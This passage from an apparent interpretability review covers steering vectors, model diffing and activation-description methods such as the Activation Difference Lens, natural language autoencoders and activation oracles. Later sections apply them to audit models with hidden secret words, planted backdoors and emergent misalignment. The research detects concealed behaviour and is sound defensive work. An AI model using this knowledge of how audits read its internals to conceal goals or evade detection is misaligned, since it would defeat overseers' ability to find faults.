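Vectors in different directions may change a model's behaviour in the same way, so a vector that works as intended isn't necessarily how the model represents that behaviour. Adding a vector may also have the opposite effect on some inputs, which the average hides.

### Different vectors with the same output

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether the effects of a steering vector determine its direction. Let $F$ stand for the layers after the intervention, which turn an activation into a score for every possible next token. Two vectors $v$ and $v'$ are observationally equivalent if

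$$F(h(x) + \alpha v) = F(h(x) + \alpha v')$$

for every prompt $x$ and every strength $\alpha$. A vector is identifiable if no vector in another direction is equivalent to it.

For small changes, the output is approximately linear in the added vector:

$$F(h + \alpha v) \approx F(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation's coordinates. Its null space consists of the vectors $v_0$ for which $J v_0 = 0$, which are the changes that have no effect on the scores. Adding one of them to $v$ gives

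$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so the linearised output stays the same. If the null space contains any vector other than zero, infinitely many directions have the same effect as $v$.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates and the later layers compute a formality score, $h_1 + h_2$. The Jacobian is $(1, 1)$, and its null space consists of the multiples of $(-1, 1)$. Adding $(2, 0)$ to an activation raises the score by 2. Adding the null-space vector $(-2, 2)$ to $(2, 0)$ gives $(0, 2)$, which also raises the score by 2. We can't distinguish $(2, 0)$ from $(0, 2)$ by measuring the score, even though they are perpendicular.

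The argument is less decisive for a real model, whose Jacobian has a row for every token in the vocabulary and only a few thousand columns. Its null space may therefore contain only zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the Jacobian's effective rank is low, but this only means that many directions have little effect, not that they have none. The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, while the definition requires the same outputs on every prompt. If the Jacobian in the example is $(1, 3)$ on a second prompt, then $(2, 0)$ still adds 2 to the score but $(0, 2)$ adds 6. Varied prompts can therefore reduce the ambiguity, but how much remains has to be measured.

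### How similar the effects are in practice

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality, politeness and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each trait, they computed a mean difference in activations from 50 pairs of prompts and added it at the middle layer, with or without a random vector perpendicular to it. Classifiers rated how strongly the generated text showed the trait. The researchers compared the ratings with and without the random vector using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, $d$ averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

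This is a fairly weak test, because the altered vector still contains all of the original. Comparing the mean difference with the first principal component of the activations is more interesting. Their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but $d$ never exceeded 0.26. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors more than 120° apart gave similar ratings. However, they would also give similar ratings if neither had much effect, and the figures for this comparison don't include text generated without steering.

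The researchers also compared the next-token scores directly, using random vectors of the same length as the mean difference. If those vectors lay in the null space, adding them would not change the scores. Adding one moved the scores 85–105% as far as steering had in Qwen, and 54–84% as far in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the mean difference with a random vector moved the scores even further. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length makes a change $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as adding the second vector to the first. Based on length alone, adding should therefore move the scores 0.71 times as far as replacing, and the ratios for Qwen were 0.67–0.73.

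So the experiments show that many vectors can produce similar trait ratings, but not that these vectors are equivalent under the paper's definition. The ratings did differ in a later test with several kinds of prompt, where $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifier's higher variance on these traits, although higher variance alone makes $d$ smaller.

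### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

In a 2024 post on an online forum, a researcher described a vector that, when added at layer 8, made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer ordinary requests with code. The researcher then used gradient descent to search for other vectors that produced the same activations at layer 16, requiring each new vector to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of them made the model write code, in a space of only 2,048 dimensions. Roger's 20 orthogonal probes had raised a similar puzzle about reading a property from activations.

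All 800 vectors could work through a single direction $g$, so the model need not have 800 separate representations of code. Suppose the effect depends only on a vector's component along $g$. The squared cosines between $g$ and a set of orthogonal vectors can't add up to more than 1, so 800 vectors can all have a cosine as high as $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$ with it. The new vectors had a length of about 20, which would give each a component of 0.7 along $g$. The original had a length of only 7, so it would need a cosine of 0.1 to have the same component. Most of each vector, including the original, would then contribute nothing to the effect.

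The new vectors stopped producing code when the researcher shortened them to a length of 7, which supports part of this explanation. But averaging should preserve a component that all the vectors share, and the plain average of the first 20 made the model refuse instead. Averages did produce code when scaled back up. The later layers therefore don't respond to a single component in a simple linear way. The search optimized vectors to reproduce the original's effect, so it shows that such vectors exist, but not that a contrast between real texts would produce them.

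### What a successful intervention still supports

If adding a vector to a model's activations makes its writing more formal, the vector is sufficient for that effect under the conditions tested. This is true even if other vectors have the same effect, but it doesn't show that the model represents formality with this vector. If the vector is the mean difference between activations on formal and informal prompts, those activations also differ by it on average, and one can test whether it separates new prompts.

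The choice of texts, layer and token position determines a unique mean difference. Suppose the average activation in the two-coordinate example is $(3, 5)$ for formal prompts and $(1, 5)$ for informal ones. The mean difference is then $(2, 0)$. The vector $(0, 2)$ steers equally well but can't separate the prompts, because their second coordinates are the same. Ablation also distinguishes the two vectors, because removing the first coordinate eliminates the difference in score between the averages, while removing the second doesn't change it. Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition compares only outputs, so it excludes this evidence, even though anyone who can steer a model can usually record its activations.

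What remains ambiguous is the meaning of the difference. If the formal prompts had an average of $(4, 4)$ instead, the mean difference would be

$$(3, -1) = (2, 0) + (1, -1)$$

The second part has no effect on the score, but it is a real difference between the prompts. Steering with the whole vector wouldn't reveal that only part of it changes the score.

Different ways of computing a direction from the same data often give similar results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the mean difference with logistic regression for honesty and compassion in two models. The cosine similarity between the two directions, averaged across layers, was 0.94–0.99 for three of the four pairs of concept and model, and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen. But Cheng and colleagues' three refusal vectors pointed in quite different directions. Ferreira da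 Silva and Heimersheim, however, found that networks respond more strongly to contrast directions than to mixtures of them, which suggests that contrast directions aren't arbitrary choices among many equivalent ones.

### How often steering pushes the wrong way

To a first approximation, the effect of a vector on one input is $J(x)v$, which can be positive for one prompt and negative for another. Early studies mostly reported averages. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined individual inputs in 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They computed mean differences from multiple-choice questions, as Panickssery and colleagues had done, and measured how much each vector raised the score of the answer showing the behaviour relative to the other answer. On several datasets, the vector lowered this relative score for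 almost half the inputs.

Part of the variation came from the question format. Although Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters "A" and "B" in the training data, some behaviours were easier to steer when the intended answer was "A" and others when it was "B". Balancing removes a constant letter component from the vector, but it can't make the model respond to the vector equally in both cases.

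Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts also tended to work with new instructions, but less well on average. They transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. This is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

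In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied 36 of these behaviour datasets in Llama 2 7B. They computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they contained an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. Every kind moved the answers in the intended direction on average, but the answers to about a third of the test questions moved the other way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no kind was clearly better than the others.

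*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer study by the same lead author, reports failure rates of 29–43%, depending on the kind of prompt. More data doesn't seem to help, since for most datasets a vector computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. A vector can therefore be very stable and still push half the inputs the wrong way. Both studies used the same model and datasets, so the second extends the first but doesn't replicate it independently.

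### Predicting where steering works

The two studies found that two properties of the activations predict which behaviours are easier to steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the pair differences $d_i$ and their mean $m$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i \cdot m}{|d_i|\,|m|}$$

The other is how well the two classes separate along $m$. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores $m \cdot h$ for the two classes, their separation is

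$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}(s^+) - \text{mean}(s^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Var}(s^+) + \text{Var}(s^-)\big)}}$$

If the class averages are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a separation of 4. With a standard deviation of 2, the separation is only 1 and the classes overlap considerably. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher separation were each correlated with larger steering effects and fewer inputs pushed in the wrong direction.

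The way examples are paired affects the agreement but not the mean difference. Suppose one class has activations $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ and the other has $(-1, 5)$ and $(-1, -5)$. Pairing activations that have the same second coordinate gives the difference $(2, 0)$ twice, so the agreement is 1. Pairing them the other way gives $(2, 10)$ and $(2, -10)$. The mean is still $(2, 0)$, but the agreement is 0.20.

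The agreement between pair differences and their mean also depends on the number of pairs, $n$. If the differences have length 1 and are all orthogonal, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the mean. An agreement of 0.32 from ten pairs is therefore no better than expected from unrelated directions. With 250 pairs, unrelated directions would give about 0.06.

High agreement can also come from a confound. Adding instructions to the training prompts made the pair differences agree much more. When the prompts had instructions but no answers, a vector computed from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full vector on most datasets. Yet the resulting vectors didn't steer better, probably because the differences all contained the effect of the instructions. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours within one prompt format than for choosing between formats.

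Separation along another line can also be misleading. The longer study found that linear classifiers could separate the activations even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But it tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations it had used to fit them, and with 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can fit almost any labels for that many activations.

Later work suggests that both measures are useful beyond these datasets. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses prompts and questions written by GPT-5 and measures the average cosine similarity between pairs of differences at the end of the prompt. Steering worked well more often in layers where this similarity was high. This average is lower than agreement with the mean. For many differences of equal length, an average pairwise cosine of 0.25 corresponds to an agreement of about 0.5.

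*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tests whether the mean difference can also show which answers steering has changed as intended. The researchers steered Gemma 2 9B, then ran the model without steering on the text that included the steered answer and checked which side of the midpoint between the class averages the activation fell on. For a preference for immediate rewards, which had high separation, the side matched the answer's behaviour at the best layer. For a survival instinct, which had low separation, successes and failures overlapped considerably. The check needs the finished answer, so it can identify a failure only after it has happened.

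### Related methods in 36 models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and the researchers add it to the activation. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation in a prompt without them.

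The 11 tasks included finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least half, or at least 90%, of the accuracy the model reached with five examples.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
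| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

These results are optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best layer for each combination of model and task. That layer varied widely, and in some models steering had no effect at any layer. They compared the models' architectures but found no clear pattern that explained why.

They also tested DoLa, which tries to make answers more factual by contrasting token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. On TruthfulQA, it clearly helped the first Llama model and Pythia but did little for most of the other eight models. These results show that it is risky to generalize from success in one or two models. The failure rates don't apply directly to contrast vectors, though, because none of the three methods adds a mean difference between two classes.

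### Adding assumptions about the data

Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that assumptions such as sparsity might make a direction identifiable, but they don't test this. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) study activation differences between pairs of texts that may differ in several unknown concepts at once. Like Hiramatsu and colleagues, they train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, but they also prove that, under certain assumptions, it identifies each concept's direction up to scale and sign.

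The proof assumes that activations represent concepts linearly and that the directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent. It also assumes that no two concepts always change together and that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. An example with two directions, $a$ for language and $b$ for gender, shows why the concepts must not always change together. Suppose that a third of the pairs differ only in language, a third only in gender, and a third in both by varying amounts. Written in terms of $a$ and $b$, these differences need one, one and two terms, or 4/3 on average. The directions $a + b$ and $b$ span the same plane, but a change in language alone now needs two terms, $(a + b) - b$, which raises the average to 5/3. The sparsest description therefore uses $a$ and $b$. If both concepts changed in every pair, either description would normally need two terms, so sparsity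 couldn't be used to choose between them.

Joshi and colleagues tested how closely the learned features correlated with labelled concepts in Gemma 2 2B. A score of 1 is a perfect match. On simple word pairs with correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.50–0.58. The advantage was smaller on more realistic texts. For refusal, their method scored 0.62, an existing SAE 0.61 and a linear probe trained with labels 0.90. The probe also scored higher on the other three realistic datasets. The theorem concerns how activations vary, so even if a direction were perfectly identified, researchers would need to intervene on it to show that the model uses it.

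### Using several directions

When pair differences disagree, the contrast may involve more than one direction. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps some directions of an activation more than others, instead of adding the same vector to every activation. Along a principal direction with mean square activation $\lambda$, it keeps the fraction

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + c}$$

where $c$ is a constant that the researcher chooses. With $c = 1$, it keeps 90% of a component whose mean square is 9 and 1% of one whose mean square is 0.01. Experiments with language models found that conceptors worked better than single vectors on several steering tasks.

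*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* applies this idea to models that control robots, using several directions that separate successful from failed attempts. When steering succeeded, the activations stayed close to the average path of earlier successes throughout the attempt. When it failed, they shifted only partway or returned to the path of earlier failures. This fits the claim that the directions matter for the task. But a robot that has grasped an object receives different camera images, so success itself may cause some of the difference in activations.

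A subspace can represent a contrast that no single vector fits, but the meaning of its directions is still ambiguous. Each extra direction may contain another confound or a component that later layers don't use, so it needs its own test.

### Checks for a claim based on a difference

- Report directional agreement and separation on new examples, along with the number of pairs and how they were matched. Repeat the contrast in another prompt format, because shared instructions raised agreement without improving steering.
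- Report the proportion of inputs pushed the wrong way, not just the average effect. In multiple-choice tests, check each answer letter separately, since Tan and colleagues found that balanced training data didn't remove letter effects.
- Compare the vector with other vectors of the same length, and look at next-token scores as well as trait ratings. Venkatesh and Kurapath's random additions barely changed most ratings but moved the scores considerably.
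- Ablate the direction as well as adding it before claiming that the model relies on it. In the two-coordinate example, two vectors steered equally well, but ablating only one of them removed the difference between the prompts.
- Test new instructions and other models before making a general claim. Tan and colleagues found weaker effects under new instructions, and Da Silva and colleagues found large differences between models.
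- Don't call a vector the model's representation of a concept just because it steers well. The 800 vectors for writing code show how many other directions may pass the same test.

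## Comparing two models on the same input

Much of the work of building a contrast between two texts goes into preventing unintended differences, such as in length, topic or capitalization. Model diffing avoids this problem by giving the same text to two versions of a model, usually to find out what fine-tuning changed. If training had no effect, the two activations would be identical, so any difference between them is an effect of training.

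### What can spoil the subtraction

The difference between the two models' activations can include effects of training other than the one being studied. For example, fine-tuning on medical questions may also change a model's tone or the length of its answers. The subtraction also assumes that the two models still use the same coordinates, which is less safe the more training separates them.

Averaging over many texts can hide a change. Write the difference on a text $x$ as

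$$\delta(x) = c + r(x)$$

where $c$ is a shift that occurs on every text and $r(x)$ is a change that depends on the text. Suppose a model behaves differently only after a rare trigger phrase, so that $r(x)$ has length 100 on one text in 10,000 and is zero on the others. It adds only 0.01 to the average, and a constant shift of length 1 would drown it out.

The choice of text therefore matters. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared four language models with their Taboo versions, which were fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They scaled the original and fine-tuned activations to equal length, took the squared distance between them, and divided it by the typical spread among neutral prompts. The median for each model ranged from 0.09 to 0.18 on neutral prompts and from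 0.26 to 0.72 on prompts that asked for the secret.

Methods that process the difference further can also show changes that don't exist. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a method that learns a dictionary of directions from two models' activations, and checks for this problem by running the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. No direction stood out the way some do after real fine-tuning, and none had a confirmed effect when used for steering.

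### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that the constant shift $c$ often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning data, even when it is measured on unrelated text. The paper's method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and takes the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each. For each position $j$, it averages the difference between the two models' activations over all the passages to get a vector $\bar\delta_j$.

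They used the logit lens and Patchscope to read the result as words, and Patchscope gave better results. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats each token in a list, such as "cat → cat, 12 → 12, ?". The pattern makes the model copy, so if we replace the activation at the last token with a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$, the model tends to output a token that the vector resembles. They also added $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 everyday requests, scaling the vector up as far as they could while keeping the text coherent.

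One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. Patchscope gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

To avoid relying on their own impressions, Minder and colleagues gave this evidence to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another language model graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the actual purpose. For most models, a 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general topic, and higher grades required details such as the specific false claims a model had learned.

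They tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which can cause emergent misalignment, where the model also behaves badly on unrelated questions. The rest were six Taboo models and the cat-loving model.

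| Evidence for the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent without ADL also received the models' unsteered answers to the 20 requests, so ADL's advantage comes from the activations, not from having more text to read. The agent without ADL did best on the Taboo models, which openly mention playing a guessing game. The reported thirtyfold advantage in finding details is 30% divided by 1%, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is large.

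Minder and colleagues then made the task harder by subtracting the activations of an earlier version of the model, from before it was trained as a chatbot. The difference now reflected all of the chat training as well as one false fact. The agent did about as well as before on the five false facts they tried, although the trace was weaker.

The trace was clearest in the first few tokens and generally weaker at later positions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) extends the method to every layer to look for backdoors, which are behaviours that occur only in response to a trigger. It also decodes the difference with the Jacobian lens. An average over unrelated text can reveal a backdoor only if training in the backdoor also shifted the activations on text without the trigger.

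### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by always representing "cake", because the training data has no documents on other topics where this would make its predictions worse.

They tested this with the kind of swap that Emneby and colleagues used for birth years, but between two models rather than two prompts. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the difference with the original model's component. If the difference points along $(1, 0)$, the fine-tuned activation is $(5, 2)$ and the original activation is $(1, 3)$, the swap produces $(1, 2)$. Unlike setting the component to zero, this gives it a value that the original model produces.

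In all three models Minder and colleagues tested, the swap made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents, so the shift is useful there. On ordinary web text, the swap improved predictions in the Qwen and Llama models, as overfitting would imply. It made them slightly worse in the Gemma model, but so did swapping along random activation differences, by a similar amount. Minder and colleagues think fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that the original values no longer worked along any direction. This is an example of the coordinate problem, and it leaves the overfitting explanation untested for Gemma.

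If a shared subject causes the trace, adding training texts on other subjects should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding one web text for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. The added text also interfered with learning the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. That model's trace fell to the baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, but it also learned the false facts less well. Weaker learning may therefore explain some of the reduction.

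### Test models as stand-ins for real ones

Researchers deliberately train models with known faults, called model organisms, to test methods for finding faults. The ADL results suggest that many of these tests are too easy. Chat training changes far more of a model's behaviour than a false fact about cakes does, yet the false fact dominated the difference. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training when they examined it alone. Training on a broader domain left a weaker trace than narrow training did.

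A method that succeeds on narrow test models may therefore fail on a model whose fault arose during long and varied training. But plenty of real fine-tuning is narrow too, so ADL can still be useful, for example to someone who downloads a model that a stranger trained on a small dataset.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) uses the lens to check the quality of test models. It takes the top 20 Patchscope tokens at each of the first five positions and asks a language model which of them relate to the training objective. A high share means the test model is unrealistically easy to read. A low share is harder to interpret, because the test model may have failed to learn the objective or may still contain other artefacts of training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that the way a test model is trained strongly affects how easy it is to interpret.

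### Natural language autoencoders

ADL's tokens can name a subject, but they can't express a sentence such as "the model avoids saying the word". A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in prose and learns to do so without any examples of correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study:

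- The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's vector, and writes a description $z$ of up to a few hundred words.
- The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one where the activation came from. It reads $z$, and a final linear map turns its last activation into an estimate $\hat h$ of the original.

The verbalizer's reward is higher the closer the estimate is:

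$$\text{reward} = -\,|h - \hat h|^2 = -2\,\big(1 - \cos(h, \hat h)\big)$$

The second form holds when both vectors have length 1. An estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.9 gets a reward of −0.2, and an unrelated one gets about −2. The verbalizer generates several descriptions for each activation, and reinforcement learning makes those with higher rewards more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to predict activations from descriptions by ordinary regression.

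The reward does not require the descriptions to be readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. In early experiments without this step, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. With this step, the descriptions remained readable, though their writing quality declined during training. The estimates captured 30–40% of the variance in activations after training on the summaries and 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

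The two parts could still have developed a private code inside normal-looking prose. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The researchers developed the method at Anthropic, which has also used it in audits before releasing models.

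### Describing differences

Differences are an unusual input for an NLA because they lack the large component that all activations share, as was also the case for ordinary sparse autoencoders. An NLA also rescales every input to the same length, so a tiny difference that is mostly noise gets as full a description as a large one.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the published NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, two Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.3 70B. They began with analogies like those Mikolov and colleagues used for word vectors. To test "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq", for example, one adds the activations for Greece and Baghdad, subtracts the one for Athens, and checks whether the description of the result contains "Iraq". Across 30,176 combinations, 80–87% of descriptions named the target word when the activations came from each word's own position. The word in Baghdad's role appeared in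 45–78% of descriptions, the word in Greece's role in 27–34%, and the subtracted word almost never.

Among descriptions that contained neither of the added words, 91–95% named the target, so the verbalizer did not need to mention Baghdad first and then name Iraq by association. The researchers also excluded every analogy in which the third word's activation had led to the target by itself, and the rate was still 77–82%. At later positions in the prompt, the smaller models depended more on such associations or stopped naming the target.

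These controls don't isolate the effect of the subtraction, since Greece plus Baghdad might suggest Iraq even without subtracting Athens. The combination also adds two activations and subtracts only one, so one copy of their shared component remains. No such copy remains in a difference between two models, so it is a harder test than the analogies.

To be used for model diffing, an NLA must also work on a fine-tuned model's activations. For lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Gemma, reconstruction was about as good as for the original models, or better. For the Taboo versions of Llama, the share of variance captured fell by 0.24–0.39 on prompts that asked for the secret and by 0.06–0.10 on neutral ones. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens.

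### Recovering secret words

For each Taboo model, Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the original and fine-tuned versions 20 neutral prompts and had the NLA describe the differences. They counted the secret word as recovered if at least one of four descriptions contained it. By this measure, they recovered it for most models, but only at some positions.

The best positions generally came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers that structure a chat. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations there don't depend on what the user writes. An auditor could therefore find the secret without designing a suitable question or having the fine-tuned model write anything. But all 20 prompts give the same difference at these positions, so they amount to only one test.

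Some words appeared regardless of the secret. With Qwen, "book" appeared for 40% of the differences from models whose secret was something else, and "song" was also frequent. Without this comparison, the NLA would have seemed very good at detecting "book".

The researchers then continued training two of the NLAs on a mixture of analogies and Taboo differences, with a reward for naming the target:

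$$\text{reward} = -\,\text{reconstruction error} + \alpha\, m$$

where $m$ is 1 if the description contains the target word and 0 otherwise. They used six secret words for training and kept seven others for the final test. On those seven, the Qwen NLA named the right word in 35.8% of cases, up from 9.2%, and mostly named each wrong word in less than 2%. The Gemma 3 12B NLA improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

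Naming more nouns doesn't fully explain the gain for Qwen, but all the test models play the same game, so the NLA may have learned specifically to look for a hidden word. The size of the bonus also mattered. With $\alpha = 0.5$ instead of 1, the Qwen NLA began to describe a guessing game at almost every position, whatever the input.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples with known answers. Some asked about a hidden instruction in the prompt, others asked yes/no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to predict the tokens before or after the activation. The oracle reads a vector $v$ by adding it to its own activation at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

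$$h' = h + |h|\,\frac{v}{|v|}$$

An NLA needs no such labels, but researchers can't ask it a particular question. They can ask an oracle "Is the user Russian?", which helps when testing a hypothesis, but the question also gives the oracle something to guess from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an unprompted NLA description mentioning Russian is therefore stronger evidence.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on activation differences and on fine-tuned models, neither of which the oracles had been trained on. Given the activations of Taboo models directly, an oracle identified 21% of secret words, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. They also gave the oracle the activation differences between the original model and models fine-tuned on equal amounts of harmful advice and ordinary chat. It did about as well as ADL, with both averaging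 around 2 out of 5. Mixing in chat had removed most of the general misalignment, so there may have been little left to find that would have earned a higher grade.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared all three methods on narrowly trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, with the same kind of agent and grading that Minder and colleagues had used:

| Harmful advice about | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Up to five prompts, no activations |
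|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

With three models and five runs each, the order of ADL and the oracle could easily change. The NLA may have scored lower because of its writing style. Its descriptions usually began with a genre, such as a blog article, and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing. The agent treated the genre labels as the main finding because they appeared in nearly every description. A different summary of the same descriptions might have scored better.

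### How a fluent description can be wrong

NLAs often invent details. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the verbalizer describe an activation from a text about Korean historical records. The description had the right theme but wrongly included a citation of a particular chronicle. Across many texts, claims about the theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations.

The reward can be high despite such mistakes. Suppose the verbalizer always mentions the same chronicle when a text is about Korean history. The reconstructor can learn that this name stands for Korean history in general, so both models score well even when the chronicle isn't in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing it. In the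 same way, "the house with the blue door" may lead a visitor to the right house even if the door is green. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately instead of relying on the overall reconstruction.

It is unclear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. The two studies used different models and measures, so both may be right.

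Oracles have similar faults. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and confidently false when the oracles were asked for details. Many apparent successes could come from text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the words near the activation and answers from those. Subtracting one model's activations from another's on the same text partly guards against this, because much of what represents the text cancels.

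Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for a Taboo model's secret word ten times per item. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. At least eight answers agreed on only 19.4% of items, but for those items the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time. Agreement doesn't protect against a systematic bias like the NLA's preference for "book", so a description of one model's difference also needs to be compared with descriptions of other models' differences.

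Researchers can check a claim about an input against the input text. No such text shows what fine-tuning changed, so to test a claim about that, they have to question the model or intervene on its activations.

### A direction shared by misaligned models

Activation differences can also be compared directly as vectors, without describing them in words. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues did this for models that had become misaligned after training on different harmful datasets. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the cosine similarity between any two models' mean-difference directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one model's direction at every layer reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating the same direction in two models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misaligned answers.

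So training on harmful advice about different subjects seems to change a model in much the same way. But all these models started from the same released model, so the result doesn't show that independently trained models would change in the same way. The shared direction may also contain a shared confound, such as a blunt style, although the ablations show that at least part of the direction contributes to the misaligned answers.

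Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components behind a misalignment direction in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. For each version, they computed the direction by subtracting the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones. They then inserted each attention head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model, and ranked the heads by how far this moved the original model's activation towards that direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions.

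They next replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output while that version wrote answers. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| Harmful advice about | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

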